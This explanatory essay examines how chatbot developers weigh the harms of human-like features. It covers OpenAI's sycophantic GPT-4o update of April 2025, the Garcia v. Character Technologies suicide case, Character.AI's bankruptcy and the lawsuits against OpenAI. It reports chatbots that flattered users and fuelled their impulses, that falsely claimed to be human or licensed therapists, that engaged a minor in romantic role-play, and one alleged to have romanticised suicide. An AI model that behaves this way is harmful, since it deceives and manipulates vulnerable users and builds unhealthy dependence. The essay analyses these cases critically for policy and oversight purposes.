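Every method of weighing a feature depends on estimates of its benefits and harms, and the developer usually makes those estimates. The developer tends to earn more when people use the product more, while users and their families bear most of the harm. A developer could therefore follow a good method and still reach the answer that suits its business.

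### What the conflict of interest can do

Suppose "I missed you" in the invented app persuades 20,000 people a year to keep a $100 subscription that they would have cancelled with the milder greeting. The developer earns an extra $2 million. The message also causes eight more crises than the milder greeting and makes 16,000 more people feel guilty. If each successful lawsuit over a crisis costs the developer $5 million, the message stops being profitable when this share of the extra crises leads to one:

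break-even share = extra revenue ÷ (extra crises × cost per lawsuit) = $2 million ÷ (8 × $5 million) = 5%

Below that share, the developer profits from a message that does much more harm than good compared with the alternative. The 16,000 people who feel guilty don't affect the profit, because people rarely sue over guilt.

Engagement doesn't always pay, though, since every reply costs money to produce. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. A subscriber who paid a flat fee and chatted all night could easily have cost the company money. But the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and both can bring in more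 money the longer someone stays. How a company charges therefore helps indicate how far to trust its analysis.

Medicine gives a rough idea of how much a conflict of interest like this distorts research. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard checks for bias didn't explain the gap. Sponsors can get a favourable result without faking anything, for instance by choosing a weak comparison or an outcome likely to look good. Chatbot developers can make the same choices, and they rarely have to disclose them to a regulator.

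### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of a developer misjudging a chatbot's personality is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Warmth can make a chatbot more sycophantic, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the risks.

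OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. The update also changed memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

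Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI has expert testers talk to each model before launch. Some thought the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and its researchers' work on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process either. The company released the update because the numbers from users were good, despite vague unease from a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call".

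By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May.

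In that account, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle changes. It kept at least part of this promise that August, when it made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

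It is hard to tell how much the conflict of interest contributed to the April release. User approval is both easy to measure and good for business, so an honest mistake and a commercial bias would have looked much the same. A charity with the same tests might have made the same decision. But a company has less reason to look for a problem with something its customers like, which may be partly why OpenAI had A/B tests in its launch process before it had a test for sycophancy. Nearly everything the public knows about the decision also comes from OpenAI, whose account leaves out how strongly the testers objected and whether anyone argued that the update would keep people using ChatGPT longer.

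### What the labs promise in writing

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI added a section telling its models to support users' relationships with other people and not to foster excessive emotional dependence. Around the same time, it began treating emotional reliance as a safety risk and trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports. Clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment. Also that October, Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend for people who wanted one. His promise is compatible with these safeguards only if OpenAI can tell a friendly manner from one that makes people dependent.

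Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. The company tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, and it accepts only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. This standard is close to the autonomy test that Manzini and colleagues proposed, but it is difficult to check from a single conversation, because the company would have to ask users weeks later whether they were glad they had relied on Claude.

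Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wrote in October 2025 that the company was not "chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time" with its Copilot assistant. The same release gave Copilot an optional animated face called Mico. A face needn't make anyone dependent, but a company that says it isn't chasing engagement should be willing to publish how such a feature affects engagement. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered "harmful manipulation" by models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm at scale. A user who can't stop chatting at night would fall far below that threshold, so other Google policies would have to deal with ordinary dependence.

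Developers' published test results are a better guide than their promises. In October 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance. As scored by its automated graders, the updated model met the company's standards in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. The improvement was large, but millions of people had been using the earlier version since August. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1.

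The two results can't be compared, because each company chose its own cases and standards, and Anthropic's figure concerns crises, not reliance. Neither result shows whether users became less dependent. A company could publish a limit in advance so that outsiders could check whether it kept to it. For example, it could promise to withdraw a feature if, among people randomly given it, the share showing signs of heightened attachment rose by more than a tenth.

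### The risk–utility test

When a product injures someone in the United States, a court may weigh its benefits and risks, however the developer weighed them. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the best-known version of this test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, and without it the product was not reasonably safe.

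A court deciding what is reasonable can consider how likely and severe the harm was, what warnings the company gave, what consumers expected (including from the marketing), and the advantages and drawbacks of each design. The Institute specifically excludes the effect of liability on a company's earnings. A developer therefore couldn't defend an affectionate message by showing that it kept people subscribed, but it could point to the comfort the message gave them.

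The test resembles the comparison with a less human-like alternative. In the invented app, the milder greeting would have given users 20,000 fewer units of comfort but prevented 120,000 units of harm, so a court that accepted those figures would probably find "I missed you" defective. But if the milder greeting gave people only 60,000 units of comfort, they would have lost 140,000 units of comfort to avoid the same 120,000 units of harm. The developer would then have a good defence, even though ten people had suffered a crisis.

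The rules vary by state. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden resembles the one the FDA places on drug makers, but it falls on the developer only after someone has been hurt. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Institute's 1998 test. The court relies mainly on whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, although each side can still present evidence about alternative designs.

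### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major test of these ideas involving a chatbot began in Florida. Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and became deeply attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Many of Garcia's claims concerned human-like design. According to the summary in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the complaint described characters that stuttered to seem nervous, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", displayed dots as if they were typing, and insisted they were real people. Some presented themselves as therapists. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that the company marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels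 alive". The Center, which campaigns for safer technology, says Garcia argued that this design made the product not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers or minors.

No court ever applied the risk–utility test to these features. The table shows how the comparison might have gone.

| Alleged feature | Reasonable alternative | What users would lose | Alleged link to Sewell's death |
|---|---|---|---|
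| Stuttering, "Uhm" and typing dots | Plain text | Some realism | Indirect, by making characters seem real |
| Characters that insist they are human | A truthful answer to a sincere question | Very little | Stronger, since Garcia alleged that he thought Daenerys was real |
| Characters presented as licensed therapists | The same conversation without the claim | Very little | Weak, since Garcia didn't allege that he believed the licence |
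| Romantic role-play with a minor | Age checks and a block for minors | Some privacy for adults | Strong, since his last messages were to a character that said it loved him |

The typing dots would be the hardest feature to condemn, because they are familiar from ordinary messaging apps and Garcia would have had to show that removing them would probably have made a difference. The false claims to be human would be much easier to condemn, because it would take so little to have the chatbot answer truthfully.

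In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit, so the ruling isn't evidence that the app caused Sewell's death. Conway held that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions" within it. She also held that the company had a duty of care because it had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. She let a claim of deceptive business practices proceed too, because Garcia had adequately alleged that "anthropomorphic design decisions" had harmed her son. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request.

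Design and expression are hard to separate in human-like features. A typing indicator is clearly part of the design. "I love you" is an expression, but a company's training and instructions affect how likely a chatbot is to write it. The features most likely to make someone dependent often look the most like speech, which the US constitution strongly protects. The defendants argued that the characters' output was protected speech, and Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to agree at that stage.

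According to Garcia's complaint, the two founders of Character.AI were working at Google in 2021 and wanted to release LaMDA, a chatbot model they had helped develop there. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that year and launched Character.AI in 2022, and in 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology and rehired them. If this is accurate, Google's internal review worked as intended, but the public got a similar product anyway. Developers have less reason to hold back a product if they expect the public to get a similar one regardless.

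Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will matter. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as extending to AI the focus on how a product works that courts had used in social media addiction lawsuits. The legal scholar Eric Goldman is more sceptical, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits could eventually overwhelm the AI industry. Garcia's case won't resolve the question, because she, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner and spare them a trial, but no jury decided whether a less human-like design would have been reasonable or would have saved Sewell's life.

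### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The evidence that lawsuits brought down a company with a dangerous design is weak. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. It was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026.

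The bankruptcy shows a limit on what lawsuits can do, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If the developer of the invented app were worth $10 million, two successful $5 million claims would take all of it, and a third family might get nothing. A developer in that position also has less reason to worry about the third crisis than about the first. US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must share what is left with its other creditors.

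Character.AI's platform will probably outlast the company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, partly to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

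Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, while under-18s' accounts and data would not pass to the buyer. This would spare adults a sudden loss like the one Replika's users suffered, but an attached user's most private conversations would belong to a company they never chose. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. They reserved the right to object but had not yet done so. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

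### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces far more litigation than Character.AI did. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most are claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The families argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

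That dispute could decide who has to prove what. If ChatGPT is a product and a family shows that its design caused the harm, the *Barker* rule could require OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would generally have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Conway's ruling supports the families' view, but a ruling by a federal judge in Florida doesn't bind a California court.

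In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith, and his family told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the chatbot led him to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. They allege that it acted as a philosophical mentor and romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he talked about suicide. A court would have to separate the chatbot's human-like manner from what it said about death. A chatbot that romanticised suicide in a dry, impersonal style would also be dangerous, although a boy might be less likely to confide in it.

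Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, joining one that Florida had filed in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. They cite the company's internal critics as evidence that it knew about the dangers. Nine state courts will consider many of these allegations in parallel and could reach different answers.

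### Who else could do the weighing

Courts, regulators and independent testers can each correct some of a developer's mistakes. The table compares them with the developer.

| Who judges | Speed | Access to data | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days | Chats, experiments and unreleased versions | Strong in engineering, varies in mental health |
| Court | Often years, after an injury | Can order disclosure of records relevant to a case | A judge and perhaps a jury, with experts for each side |
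| Regulator | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Can demand records within its legal powers | Depends on its staff |
| Independent tester | Days to months | Usually only the public product | Can be strong in psychology or child safety |

Courts are slowest. Conway's ruling came about 15 months after Sewell's death and didn't decide any of the disputed facts. But a court can make a company hand over internal messages, which in a case like the April 2025 update could show whether staff had discussed engagement. Courts also hear mainly severe cases, so none of the 16,000 people who feel guilty in the invented app would be likely to appear before a judge.

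Regulators can sometimes act without waiting for a trial, as Italy's data protection authority did with Replika. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they made money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they tested for harm. Those are the right questions, but a regulator without its own specialists may struggle to judge the answers. Statutes that bar particular features spare regulators some of that work but are less flexible.

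Independent testers can examine a chatbot as soon as the public can use it. They can find bad replies, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens, and use their findings to produce the kind of public ratings that Goutbeek proposes. But they usually can't see whether people became more dependent over the following year. They need the developer's cooperation to study that, as the MIT researchers had in their trial with OpenAI, and a company can refuse or choose whom it works with.

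Developers can reply that only they can compare two versions of a feature on a million people, see within days what has changed, and switch off the worse one. No court or regulator could have reversed the GPT-4o update within five days of its release. An outside reviewer who had to approve every change might also delay safety fixes, such as the instructions OpenAI rewrote that Sunday night.

This is a strong argument for letting developers run the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide alone what counts as passing. OpenAI had the data before the launch and misread it because it put the most trust in measures of what people liked. Reversing a change quickly also helps less when the product is very popular. If a feature caused ten crises per million users a year, spread evenly, a chatbot with 500 million users would have about 55 in four days. Developers are also the only ones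 with the data partly because they choose not to share it.

A developer could run the tests on its chatbot while an outside body judges the results. Before a test, the two would agree on the alternative version to compare, the harms to measure and the result that would stop a launch. The developer would then give the body the full results, with users' private conversations removed. For urgent fixes, the developer could act first and report afterwards. In April 2025, such a body might have insisted on a sycophancy test, or at least asked why experienced testers felt uneasy about a model that users liked. The body would need secure funding from someone other than the developer, since an assessor who relies on the developer to renew its contract also has a reason to be lenient.
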